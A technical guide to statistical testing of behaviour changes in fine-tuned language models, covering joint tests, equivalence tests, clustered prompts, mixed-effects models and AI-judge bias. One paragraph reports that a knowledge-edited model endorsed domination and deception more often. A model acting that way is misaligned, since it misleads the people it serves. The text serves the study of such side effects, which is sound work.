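A confidence interval for each measure shows both the direction of a change and its plausible size. Ordinary 95% intervals are too narrow when the measures are considered together. If four of them are independent, all four contain the true values only 81% of the time. Simultaneous intervals are wide enough that all of them contain the true values at least 95% of the time. The simplest method divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of measures, so four measures each get a 98.75% interval, which extends 2.50 standard errors either side of the estimate. In the example, that distance is 5 points, and the interval for measure D runs from a fall of 1.4 points to a rise of 8.6. All four intervals include zero, so none establishes a direction.

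Wider intervals, extending 3.08 standard errors on either side of the estimate, cover every weighted combination of the four measures, including combinations chosen after seeing the data. Reversing the sign of C and averaging the four changes gives 3.3 points, with a standard error of 1 point, so the interval runs from 0.2 to 6.4. The joint test therefore detected a pattern in which A, B and D tended to rise while C fell.

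The p-value is a poor guide to the size of a change, because with enough prompts almost any change becomes significant. Suppose training truly raises the rate of an unwanted response by half a percentage point, and 10% of prompts change outcome in either direction. With 400 prompts, the standard error is 1.6 points, and a test will usually miss the change. With 40,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.16 points, so the same half-point change has an expected z-value of 3.2, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.002.

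Percentage points can also mislead when a behaviour is rare. A rise from 1% to 3% and a rise from 50% to 52% are both 2 points, but the first triples the number of unwanted responses. Reporting the rates before and after training along with the interval avoids the problem.

### Improvement and harm count alike

The joint test ignores the signs of the z-values. If every z-value in the example had the opposite sign, three unwanted behaviours would have become rarer and one more common, but the p-value would still be 0.027. A developer who wants to know whether a fine-tune did harm needs a one-sided test.

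For a single measure, *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes an exact one-sided version of McNemar's test to detect lost accuracy in models modified to run more efficiently. The test checks whether more than half of the questions whose result changed got worse. In the earlier example with 24 prompts that got worse and 10 that got better, the one-sided p-value is 0.012, half the two-sided value.

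For a set of measures coded so that higher is worse, there are at least three options. In the example they give the following results:

| One-sided test | p-value | With all signs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the four changes | 0.036 | 0.96 |
| Sum of squares, counting only the changes for the worse | 0.018 | 0.33 |
| Smallest one-sided p-value, with Bonferroni correction | 0.14 | 0.27 |

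The average lets an improvement in one behaviour offset harm in another. The other two tests do not, so they suit a developer who would not accept more dangerous advice in exchange for fewer insults. For independent measures, the second test's p-value comes from a mixture of chi-square distributions, as it does for a common shift that cannot be negative. If the measures are correlated, an evaluator can use sign-flipping.

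An evaluator who uses a one-sided test must choose the test and its direction before seeing the data, because choosing the direction afterwards doubles the false-positive rate of a single test. Some measures need a two-sided test because a change in either direction can be harmful. For example, a model may be more dangerous if it refuses less, but may turn away legitimate questions if it refuses more.

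### Searching for unexpected side effects

A joint test covers only the measures that someone thought to include. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, describe a method that uses language models to propose the measures. It compares an original model with a modified one as follows:

1. Sort the prompts into groups by topic, and have both models respond to the same prompts.
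2. Divide the prompts in each group into a proposing set and a testing set.
3. Show a language model 20 responses from each of the two models, all from the proposing set, and ask it to describe how they differ.
4. Give a second language model that description and a single response from the testing set, without revealing which model wrote it. The second model rates from 0 to 100 how well the response fits the description of the original model.
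5. Use a one-sided Mann-Whitney test to check whether the original model's responses receive higher ratings than the modified model's.
6. Apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure across all the descriptions, with a false discovery rate of 5%.

The Mann-Whitney test compares the ranks of two sets of scores. It is closely related to AUC, the probability that a random response from the original model scores higher than a random one from the modified model. An AUC of 0.5 means the description is useless for telling the models apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

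Splitting the data between proposing and testing guards against choosing measures after seeing the scores. The first language model searches for differences between the responses it is given, and even two samples of 20 responses from the same model will differ in some respects. Testing on those same responses could confirm a difference between the models that does not exist.

The method keeps all responses to one prompt in the same set, so a description cannot pass just by matching the content of particular questions.

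Pope and colleagues first tried the method on known differences. For each of 36 personas, such as a narcissist or someone interested in music, they instructed one copy of a Gemini model to answer as that persona and compared it with a copy without the instruction. They ran each comparison four times. In every run, at least one prompt group unrelated to the persona produced a validated description that a judge matched to the persona. The share of unrelated groups that did so averaged 65%, and ranged from 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights to 88% for a desire to influence the world. These differences came from prompting and were mostly easy to detect, with an average AUC of 0.94, so the trial provides little evidence about subtle effects of fine-tuning.

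They then studied three changes to model weights. Reasoning distillation trained a Llama model on step-by-step reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Knowledge editing altered ten facts directly in a model's weights, and unlearning used fine-tuning to remove knowledge of Harry Potter. The table shows the average number of validated descriptions over three runs:

| Change to the model | Statements of traits and opinions | Unfinished sentences | Questions about misconceptions |
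|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 of 135 | 25.3 of 50 | 12.7 of 15 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 of 135 | 37.3 of 50 | 12.7 of 15 |
| Unlearning | 0 of 135 | 10 of 50 | 0.7 of 15 |

Knowledge editing had the most surprising side effects. One edit changed the place where a man was living when he died to Tirana, the capital of Albania, and the edited model often brought up Albanian or Soviet politics on unrelated prompts. It also endorsed domination and deception more often. A standard test that measures the probability of answering "yes" to each statement barely detected these changes, with an average shift of about 0.015. After unlearning, the model gave more incomplete or incorrect endings to sentences about real people and topics, although the effect was mild.

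A validated description can still be wrong in some details. The test shows only that the description helps a language model tell the two sets of responses apart, and many descriptions combine several differences in tone and content. The results also depend on the prompts, so the method can miss rare failures. The method is therefore best for generating candidate descriptions, which an evaluator can turn into defined measures and test on new prompts.

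The paper takes the zero in the unlearning row as a sign that the method does not report differences where none exist. Comparing a model with itself would test this more directly. The zero does not show that unlearning left those traits unchanged. With 400 ratings per unlearning test, the paper's power formula implies that a single real difference would need an AUC of about 0.62 to have an 80% chance of passing the strictest threshold.

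### What could the test have detected?

The same calculation for an ordinary paired test gives the minimum detectable change, the smallest true change that the test would detect with a stated power. A two-sided test at the 0.05 level rejects the null hypothesis if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates vary around the true change, and 80% of them lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. For 80% of estimates to exceed the threshold, the true change must therefore be 0.84 standard errors beyond it:

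$$\text{minimum detectable change} = (1.96 + 0.84) \times \text{standard error} = 2.8 \times \text{standard error}$$

In the first section's refusal example, the standard error was 1.92 points, so the minimum detectable change was 5.4 points. It would rise to 7.4 points if refusals were one of 20 measures with a Bonferroni correction. Halving the minimum detectable change takes four times as many prompts.

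A joint test has no single minimum, because its power depends on the pattern of changes, as the previous section's power table shows.

A power calculation should use the standard error and a change that would matter in practice. Some researchers instead calculate the power to detect the change they observed, but this only restates the p-value. A result with $p$ = 0.05 has about 50% power by that calculation, and any non-significant result has less.

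### Showing that a change is small

A non-significant result is not in itself evidence that the model's behaviour stayed the same. As Hemerik puts it, a researcher who does not reject the null hypothesis makes no claim at all. To show that a change is small, the evaluator has to state an equivalence bound $m$ in advance and then reject the null hypothesis that the true change is at least $m$ in either direction.

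The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST). One tests whether the change is above $-m$, and the other whether it is below $+m$. The evaluator concludes that the change lies within the bound only if both tests are significant at the 0.05 level. This is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval lies entirely between $-m$ and $+m$. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test allows a 5% error at its own end. The evaluator doesn't need to correct for running two tests, because the true change cannot be both below $-m$ and above $+m$.

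The table applies a bound of ±5 points to four invented results:

| Change | Standard error | p-value for any change | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.62 | −2.3 to 4.3 | Within the bound |
| 1 | 4 | 0.80 | −5.6 to 7.6 | Inconclusive |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.012 | 0.3 to 1.7 | A real change, within the bound |
| 7 | 2 | 0.0005 | 3.7 to 10.3 | A real change, not shown to be within the bound |

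The first two rows have the same estimated change, and neither is significant. The second has the higher p-value because its study is noisier. Its results do not rule out a rise of 7 points, so the higher p-value is not stronger evidence of stability.

*MoE-Sieve* (2026) gives a real example, comparing a less resource-intensive way of fine-tuning with the full version over eight random seeds. For one model, the average difference was −0.08 points on a mathematics benchmark and +0.30 on a database benchmark, with almost identical p-values of 0.75 and 0.77. The interval for the mathematics result was well within ±2 points, but the interval for the database result, −2.04 to 2.64, extended beyond that bound.

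The third row of the table also has a published example. *NOLLI* (2026) presents a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, and found significant differences between the two languages for four models. The differences were all 4.8 points or less, and the paper calls them "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent" under its bound of ±10 points.

That conclusion depends on the bound. A tolerance of 10 points, which *NOLLI* took from the width of its difficulty levels, would be very generous for a safety measure. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) justifies a bound of 5 points by comparing it with gaps of 30 to 48 points between groups of models, and repeats its tests with bounds of 3 and 7. For a harmful behaviour, a developer should instead base the bound on how much extra harm would be acceptable. If only deterioration matters, one of the two tests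 is enough, and this is called a non-inferiority test.

Narrow bounds need many prompts. If a share $p_d$ of prompts changes outcome and the true average change is zero, 80% power requires about

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2\, p_d}{m^2}$$

When 15% of prompts change, this gives about 510 prompts for a bound of ±5 points, 3,200 for ±2 and 12,800 for ±1. These numbers are higher if the true change is not zero.

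*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), a single-author preprint, gives tables based on the same reasoning but uses 0.842 in place of 1.282. Each one-sided test then has 80% power, but both pass only 60% of the time. Correcting this raises the number of items needed by about 39%, from 2,164 to about 3,000 for one common benchmark.

Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model (for example, one stored with less numerical precision) performs as well as the original. None of the claims had a bound set in advance. In the preprint, Singh describes them as insufficiently supported but does not call any of them false.

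Even a well-supported claim that two models are equivalent on average does not rule out changes on individual prompts. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed and original models on various tasks. In 145 comparisons, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of these they answered different questions correctly. A developer should therefore report how many prompts got worse and how many got better alongside the average change.

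### Claiming that no measure changed materially

Developers often want to claim that a fine-tune left a whole set of behaviours essentially unchanged. That claim requires every measure to pass its own equivalence test. A non-significant joint test is not enough, and neither is an equivalence test on the average score, where opposite changes could cancel out.

These tests need no correction for multiple testing, however many measures there are. Suppose the claim is false because the rate of dangerous medical advice rose by more than its bound. The developer would still make the claim only if every test passed. The medical advice test has at most a 5% chance of passing wrongly, and requiring the other tests to pass as well cannot raise the probability of a false claim. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) applies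 the same principle to the two halves of a single equivalence test.

Requiring every test to pass avoids the need for a multiple-testing correction, but it lowers power. If nothing has changed and each of four independent tests has 90% power to show it, all four pass only 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time. With 20 measures, all pass only 12% of the time. Raising the overall power to 90% would take about 38% more prompts per measure for four measures, and about 82% more for 20. Less power is lost when the measures are positively correlated, because the tests then tend to pass or fail together.

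If some of the tests fail, the developer may still want to list the measures that passed. Each listed measure is a separate claim that could be wrong, so the list does need a correction such as Holm's. *NOLLI* applied one when it reported equivalence for each of 12 models.

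## What must be true of the responses for the tests to hold?

The p-values in the previous sections are correct only if the scores contain as much independent information as the formulas assume. That depends on how the evaluator chose the prompts, how many responses each prompt received, and which prompts' scores tend to change together. For example, an evaluator usually learns much less from six paraphrases of one question than from six different questions.

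### More prompts or more responses per prompt

As the first section explained, extra responses mainly help a claim about the prompts in the test, while a claim about all prompts of the same kind needs more prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives the variance of the average paired difference when each checkpoint answers $n$ independent prompts $r$ times:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{before}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{after}}^2}{r}\right)$$

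Here $\omega^2$ measures how much the true change differs from prompt to prompt, and each $\sigma^2$ measures how much the responses to one prompt vary. Sampling more responses per prompt shrinks only the second term. If the claim covers only the $n$ prompts in the test, $\omega^2$ drops out.

In the paper's example, $\omega^2$ is 1/9, each $\sigma^2$ is 1/6, and there are 198 prompts. Going from one response per prompt to ten lowers the minimum detectable change from about 13 percentage points to about 7.5. Unlimited responses would lower it only to 6.6. Using the same 1,980 responses per checkpoint on 1,980 different prompts would lower it to 4.2 percentage points.

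*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) and *How Low Can You Go* (2026) also conclude, for other estimates, that one response per prompt is the most precise design when the number of responses is fixed and the supply of prompts is unlimited. Larsen recommends at least three responses per prompt, but for the different purpose of correctly labelling each prompt as one the model refuses or answers.

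An evaluation can also run out of prompts. In an analysis of MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, Messing found that error stopped falling once the evaluation had used every question, and that it was then more useful to add new wordings of the instructions. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) shows that if the claim concerns a fixed benchmark of $N$ questions and the evaluator samples $M$ of them, the variance from the choice of questions is multiplied by $1 - M/N$, so it is zero when the evaluator uses them all.

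The best balance between more questions and more responses per question differs between tasks. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* describes two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. Results varied more from question to question on the task of solving word problems about tables, and more between attempts at the same question on the task of judging whether arguments are valid. Repeated responses therefore help more on the second task.

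Collecting more prompts or responses does not justify a claim about a different kind of prompt. For example, a sample of direct requests for harmful help, however large, does not represent disguised requests.

### What a test means under greedy decoding

At temperature zero, a checkpoint gives the same response to a prompt every time, apart from the numerical differences described in the first section. Any difference in scores is then a real difference on the tested prompts, so the evaluator needs no p-value for a claim about those prompts alone. A p-value still matters for a claim about other prompts of the same kind, but it accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts.

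In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Singh, Le and colleagues (2026) used deterministic decoding on 50 school mathematics questions to score how closely a model's ordinary answers resemble its step-by-step ones. They state that the uncertainty in their scores reflects variation across questions rather than across generations. They repeated the measurement with different hardware and software, and the main scores, between 1.4 and 1.9, agreed to within 0.08.

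Five identical greedy responses to a prompt count as one observation, but in practice greedy responses may differ between runs. Larsen compared five greedy runs and found that Llama 3.1 8B gave the same text every time for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B for 17.6%. The safety label changed between runs for 5.1% of prompts with Llama and 9.2% with Qwen, partly because the judge was inconsistent. Running the earlier checkpoint twice shows how many labels change without any training.

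### Why the temperature should match deployment

Greedy decoding removes most of the response noise, but it can hide or exaggerate a change. Suppose a model's first word decides whether it refuses, and fine-tuning lowers the probability of refusal from 0.9 to 0.6 on every prompt. At temperature 1, refusals fall by 30 percentage points. Under greedy decoding, both checkpoints always refuse, so the test detects no change. If the probability instead falls from 0.55 to 0.45, refusals drop from 100% to zero under greedy decoding, but by only 10 points at temperature 1.

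Lowering the temperature may not improve precision. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* considers true-or-false questions for which a model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, the variance between questions is 1/12 and the response noise is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero, the noise disappears but the variance between questions rises to 1/4, so the total for one response per question is unchanged, and sampling more responses to each question can no longer reduce it. When the answer is a single token, the paper recommends reading the model's probability for that answer directly, which removes the noise without changing the temperature.

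An evaluation should use the deployed model's temperature, and if users can change it, the evaluator can plan tests at several settings. Larsen recommends low temperatures for safety-critical deployments because refusals are more stable at those settings, but this advice is about running a model rather than evaluating it.

### Thirty questions with six paraphrases each

Evaluators often write several versions of each question to avoid depending on one wording. Those versions form a cluster, a group of prompts whose scores are correlated. Suppose an evaluator has 6 paraphrases of each of 30 questions, or 180 prompts in all, and that the paired differences within a question have a correlation $\rho$ of 0.5.

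If each difference has variance $\sigma^2$, the sum of six independent differences has variance $6\sigma^2$. Correlated differences add a covariance of $0.5\sigma^2$ for each of the 30 ordered pairs, which brings the total to $21\sigma^2$, or 3.5 times as much. For clusters of $m$ prompts, the general factor is

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

The 180 answers therefore carry as much information as about 51 independent ones (180/3.5). Writing more paraphrases adds little, because with this correlation, answers to 30 questions can never carry more information than 60 independent answers.

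Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the measure rises by 9 points. A test that treats all 180 prompts as independent has a standard error of 3.7 points and gives $p$ = 0.016. The correct standard error is 7.0 points, which gives a $p$ of about 0.2.

When nothing has changed, the naive z-values are √3.5 = 1.87 times too large on average, so a test at the 0.05 level gives false positives 29% of the time. The joint test does worse. The table assumes that each measure has its own 30 questions with the same correlation:

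| Measures | Naive joint test | Naive separate tests with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 4 | 61% | 55% |
| 10 | 88% | 76% |
| 20 | 98% | 89% |

The joint statistic sums the squared z-values, each of which is 3.5 times too large on average. With one measure, the average statistic is 3.5 instead of 1, below the threshold of 3.84. With four, it is 14 instead of 4, above the threshold of 9.49. The threshold rises more slowly than the number of measures because chance variation partly averages out across them, but the error from ignoring clusters does not, since it affects every measure in the same direction. The Bonferroni correction does not help much because it corrects for the number of tests, not for standard errors that are too small.

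### How strong is the correlation in practice?

The single-author preprint *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimated such correlations on two benchmarks. Mathematics problems generated from the same template had a correlation of 0.74. Programming tasks from the same software repository had a correlation of only 0.037, but even that gives a design effect of 1.7 when there are 20 tasks per repository.

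*Adding Error Bars to Evals* reports standard errors for real models with and without an adjustment for clusters of related questions. The adjusted standard error was 3.05 times the unadjusted one on DROP and 1.10 times on RACE-H, both of which ask several questions about each passage. It was 1.88 times the unadjusted one on MGSM, which translates the same questions into several languages.

These figures describe the scores of one model at a time. Paired differences can be less correlated, because subtraction leaves only any tendency of training to change scores on related prompts together. The evaluator should therefore estimate the correlation from the differences, as with correlations between measures.

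*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* puts each prompt, its paraphrases and all their responses in one cluster. The 5,200 responses in one of its tests form only 8 clusters, and the 2,100 in another form 83. One equivalence test instead treats 195 prompts as independent, although they form 75 clusters. Its interval ran from −0.334 to 0.139 standard deviations, inside the bound of ±0.4. If the clusters were equal in size, a correlation above roughly 0.4 between prompts in the same cluster would widen the interval beyond that bound. The paper acknowledges the problem and keeps only the weaker claim that it found no significant effect.

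*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites work by Abadie and colleagues showing that whether a group is a cluster depends on how the study selected its data, not on correlation alone. Qiu demonstrates this with mathematics problems grouped by subject and difficulty. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 58% of the time when the mix of groups varied between samples, but 99% of the time when every sample had the same mix. An evaluator who always tests the same topics in the same proportions, and makes claims only about those topics, does not need to treat topics as clusters. The evaluator does need to treat the paraphrased questions as clusters if they stand for other questions that could have been asked.

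An evaluator who uses some prompts to choose the measures and others to test them must also keep clusters together, with all versions of a question in the same set. Qiu's first analysis divided problems within each difficulty level, and most of the original questions in one set also appeared in the other at a different level.

### Treating each cluster as one unit

When the clusters are the same size, the simplest remedy is to average the paired differences within each question and analyse the 30 averages. For several measures, each question contributes one vector of averages, and the sample size for Hotelling's test is 30.

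A cluster-robust covariance matrix also handles clusters of different sizes. Let $\mathbf{u}_g$ be the sum over all prompts in cluster $g$ of $\mathbf{d}_i - \bar{\mathbf{d}}$, the difference vector minus its overall average. With $G$ clusters and $n$ prompts,

$$\hat{V} = \frac{G}{G-1}\cdot\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\mathbf{u}_g\mathbf{u}_g^\top$$

This matrix replaces the ordinary $\hat{V}$ in the Wald statistic. Adding up the differences within each cluster before multiplying keeps the covariances within that cluster, including those between different measures. With clusters of equal size, the result is the same as analysing the cluster averages.

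The evaluator can also resample whole clusters, a method called the cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw 30 questions at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep every paraphrase, response and measure that belongs to each drawn question.
3. Recompute the average changes.
4. Repeat thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results for each measure as its confidence interval.

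*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, uses this method and also treats repeated responses to one question as a cluster. To test the joint null hypothesis, an evaluator can instead flip the signs of whole clusters and recompute $T^2$, as in the earlier section on joint tests.

Scores can share more than one source of variation. A regression in *Framing the Narrative* (2026) uses answers to 116 survey questions, with up to 2,700 biographical profiles per question, so two answers can share a question or a profile. When a robustness check clustered the standard errors by both, the estimates stayed the same, but several small effects of race and age were no longer significant.

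All these methods need enough clusters. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters for cluster-robust standard errors, and estimates that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests at the 5% level give false positives 8% to 12% of the time. In the paraphrase example, a joint test of four measures with the cluster-robust matrix and the chi-square threshold of 9.49 would still give false positives about 11% of the time. The F conversion raises the threshold to 12.2 and lowers the rate to 5% if the cluster averages are normally distributed.

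The bootstrap can fail when there are few clusters. Qiu found that its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with 10 templates, 53% with two repositories and never with one, because every resample of a single cluster is the same. Estimating the correlation from earlier data and widening the ordinary intervals accordingly raised coverage to between 93% and 98%. This did not work for a measure that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, where coverage was only 76% with 10 templates. Safety evaluations that count a prompt as failed if any of several responses is harmful may have the same difficulty.

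### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model describes the dependence directly. Its fixed effects are the quantities the evaluator wants to estimate, such as the average change in each measure. Its random effects are deviations specific to particular prompts or clusters, which the model treats as draws from a distribution whose variance it estimates. If each of 200 prompts has a random baseline, the model estimates one variance for the baselines instead of 200 separate parameters. This avoids the misleading p-value that separate baselines produced in the nested-model section.

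For several measures, an evaluator can write the score on measure $k$ of response $r$ to prompt $i$ in cluster $g$ at checkpoint $c$ as

$$y_{kcgir} = \alpha_k + \beta_k c + a_{kg} + b_{kgi} + (u_{kg} + v_{kgi})\,c + \varepsilon_{kcgir}$$

Here $c$ is −½ before training and ½ after it, so that the model does not assume more variation at one checkpoint than at the other. The terms are:

| Term | Meaning |
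|---|---|
| $\alpha_k$ | Average level of measure $k$ |
| $\beta_k c$ | Average change in measure $k$ (the measure-by-checkpoint term) |
| $a_{kg}$, $b_{kgi}$ | Random baselines of the cluster and the prompt |
| $u_{kg}$, $v_{kgi}$ | How far the change in this cluster or prompt departs from the average change |
| $\varepsilon_{kcgir}$ | Variation between responses to the same prompt |

The reduced model for the joint null hypothesis leaves out $\beta_k c$ for every measure and keeps all the random effects:

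$$y_{kcgir} = \alpha_k + a_{kg} + b_{kgi} + (u_{kg} + v_{kgi})\,c + \varepsilon_{kcgir}$$

A likelihood-ratio test compares the two with $K$ degrees of freedom.

Subtracting the score before training from the score after it cancels the random baselines but not $u_{kg}$. In the paraphrase example, $u_{kg}$ makes the paired differences correlated. A model with baselines for questions and prompts but without $u_{kg}$ would reproduce the naive test and its 29% false-positive rate.

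If the measures score the same responses, the model must also let the random effects and the noise correlate across measures. Otherwise it ignores correlations between measures, as a plain sum of squared z-values does. With many measures, this requires more covariances than most evaluations can estimate, so Hotelling's test on the cluster averages is more practical.

For yes-or-no scores, a logistic model can include the same structure. NIST found that such models, when well specified, gave narrower confidence intervals than simple averages, but they require more assumptions. The UK's AI Security Institute offers HiBayES, a framework of Bayesian models for nested evaluation data. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) studies a Bayesian model with clusters for small evaluations.

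### Why repeated responses need their own term

Training rarely affects every prompt equally. If each checkpoint answers a prompt ten times, an unusual change on that prompt appears in all ten responses. The statistical model includes a prompt-by-checkpoint random effect, $v_{kgi}$, so that the change counts as one piece of evidence about prompts in general rather than ten.

Suppose the true changes on 100 unrelated prompts are drawn from a distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the responses to each prompt have a variance of 0.15. A statistical model in which only the baseline varies randomly between prompts gives false positives about 18% of the time with ten responses per prompt from each checkpoint, and about 59% of the time with 100. With one response, the rate is the intended 5%, because the model cannot separate prompt-specific changes from response noise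 and includes both in its standard error.

### Comparing the fits

Software usually offers two ways to fit a mixed-effects model. Maximum likelihood uses all the data but slightly underestimates the variances, much as dividing a sum of squares by $n$ instead of $n-1$ does. Restricted maximum likelihood corrects this by using only the part of the data that does not depend on the fixed effects.

That correction makes restricted likelihoods unsuitable for testing $\beta_k$. The full and reduced models have different fixed effects, so their restricted likelihoods refer to different parts of the data, and the difference between those likelihoods does not measure an improvement in fit. The test should compare maximum likelihood fits of both models. The evaluator can then refit the full model by restricted maximum likelihood to report standard errors. With few clusters, simulating from the reduced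 model gives a more accurate p-value than the chi-square distribution.

The ordinary chi-square distribution gives p-values that are too large when testing whether a random effect is needed, because the null hypothesis sets the effect's variance to zero, the lowest value a variance can have. For one such variance, the right reference distribution is approximately an equal mixture of zero and a chi-square, as it is for a common shift that cannot be negative. A statistic of 3.0 gives $p$ = 0.083 under the ordinary chi-square distribution but 0.042 under the mixture.

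*LMEMs for post-hoc analysis of HPO Benchmarking* (Geburek, Mallik and colleagues, 2024) uses mixed-effects models to compare methods for tuning machine-learning systems. It illustrates the likelihood-ratio test with two models that differ only in a random effect for the benchmark, and gives the ordinary chi-square as the reference distribution. When the test is of a single variance, that distribution makes p-values too large. An evaluator who relies on them may drop a random effect that belongs in the model, and then get too many false positives when testing for a change. It is safer to keep the random effects that the design implies without testing them first.

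An estimated random-effect variance of zero is also weak evidence that the scores are independent. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) describes an early simulation in which yes-or-no scores were weakly clustered, but the software estimated both random-effect variances at zero. This reduced the model to an ordinary regression, which does not account for clustering.

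### A joint test of several models

In a single-author preprint from August 2026, Mandujano Reyes also used simulations to compare one joint test with separate tests. Four models of equal ability answered the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs without correction gave at least one false positive in 19.2% of 2,000 simulations. The rate was 4.2% with a Bonferroni correction and 5.2% with a single F-test of whether all four models are equal.

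The preprint then applied the F-test to six open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Their accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. With questions included in the analysis, $F$ was 4.45 ($p$ = 0.0005). Leaving them out lowered $F$ to 2.90 ($p$ = 0.013), because differences in difficulty between questions then counted as noise. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly without correction, and three did with a Bonferroni or Holm correction.

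The first mixed-effects model in the study had a random effect for each of the 14 subjects but none for individual questions. The standard error of a difference between two models was 1.57 percentage points. Adding a random effect for each question lowered it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from an ordinary paired comparison. Omitting that effect increased the standard error by as much as discarding about 31% of the questions would.

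The corrected statistical model still assumes that a subject affects all six models equally. If some models are particularly good at law or physics, the differences between models will be correlated within subjects, which the statistical model doesn't account for. This matters less for a claim about these 14 subjects than for one about subjects in general, which would need a model-by-subject random effect.

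The study compares several models on one measure, so its F-test would suit a series of checkpoints from one training run. Comparing two checkpoints on several measures also calls for a joint test that accounts for differences between questions, but this F-test is unsuitable. It assumes that the difference between two models has the same variance for every pair, whereas changes in refusals, answer length and a judge's ratings can have very different variances and correlations. Hotelling's test, or a mixed-effects model that includes those variances and correlations, should be used instead.

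## What if another AI model assigns the scores?

The tests so far treat every score as correct. In many evaluations, the scores come from another AI model, called a judge, which mislabels some responses. If the judge's error rates are the same for both checkpoints, its mistakes make real changes harder to detect. If it errs more on one checkpoint than on the other, the scores can differ significantly even when the behaviour hasn't changed.

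### Equal and unequal error rates

Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy on a yes-or-no measure, such as whether a response is harmful. Sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that the judge labels harmful. Specificity is the share of harmless responses that it labels harmless. If the true rate of harmful responses is $\theta$, the judge reports on average

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{sensitivity}\times\theta + (1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\theta)$$

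If both numbers are the same for both checkpoints, subtracting one observed rate from the other gives

$$\text{observed difference} = (\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1)\times\text{true difference}$$

If the scoring model has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the observed difference is 85% of the true difference. A true rise from 10% to 15% appears as a rise from 13.5% to 17.75%, which makes it harder to detect. If the true difference is zero, the expected observed difference is also zero, so the test keeps its 5% false-positive rate.

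The shrinkage can be large. In the preprint *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan checked a judge on published answers to 200 medical questions. The judge labelled every correct answer safe but only 77% of the harmful answers harmful. If it made the same errors on a fine-tuned model's answers, a measured harmful rate of 54% would mean a true rate of about 70%.

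Now suppose, in an invented case, that fine-tuning changes only the style of the responses. The new checkpoint explains the subject of a harmful request before refusing it, and the judge mistakes some of these explanations for help. Its specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.90 for the new checkpoint, while its sensitivity stays at 0.90:

| Share of all responses | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 10% | 10% |
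| Harmful and labelled harmful | 9% | 9% |
| Harmless but labelled harmful | 4.5% | 9% |
| **Total labelled harmful** | **13.5%** | **18%** |

With 1,000 independent responses from each checkpoint, the standard error of the difference is 1.63 points, so $z$ = 4.5/1.63 = 2.8 and $p$ = 0.006. Collecting more responses makes the problem worse, because the standard error shrinks while the bias stays the same. With 4,000 responses from each checkpoint, the expected $z$ is 5.5.

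Epidemiologists have studied this problem, which they call differential misclassification, since the 1950s. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applies their result to language-model judges: the bias in a comparison is the difference between the two groups' signed errors, where the signed error is the judge's rate minus the true rate. Here the signed errors are +3.5 and +8 points. The judge's overall accuracy of 92% does not show this difference.

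Unequal errors can also hide a real change. Suppose the true rate of harmful responses rises from 10% to 15%, but the harmful responses become subtler and the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.60. The judge then labels 13.5% of responses harmful before training and 13.25% after it.

The same judge with the same instructions can have different error rates on the original and fine-tuned models' responses, because some responses are harder to label than others. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges with a basic prompt classified 96.6% of all items correctly but only 61.8% of the ambiguous ones. The ambiguous items accounted for 359 of the 406 errors. A fine-tune that makes more responses ambiguous would therefore raise the judge's error rate.

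### One judge for every measure

Evaluators often use one judge for a whole set of measures. If the fine-tuned model's new style makes that judge slightly stricter, every measure can move in the same direction, and the result looks like a joint change in behaviour.

Even a very small bias matters. Suppose specificity falls by only one point, from 0.95 to 0.94, on each of 20 measures. Each measure has a true rate of 10% before and after training, and its own 1,000 responses per checkpoint. The judge then reports a rise of 0.9 points on every measure, which is about 0.6 standard errors. The false-positive rates are:

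| Test | False positives |
|---|---|
| One measure alone | 9% |
| 20 separate tests with Bonferroni | 14% |
| Joint test (sum of squared z-values) | 26% |
| Test of the average score | 74% |

The tests that best detect small changes spread over many measures are also the most vulnerable to a small bias in the judge's scores across those measures. A significant joint result is more convincing if it includes measures that need no judge, such as whether generated code passes its tests.

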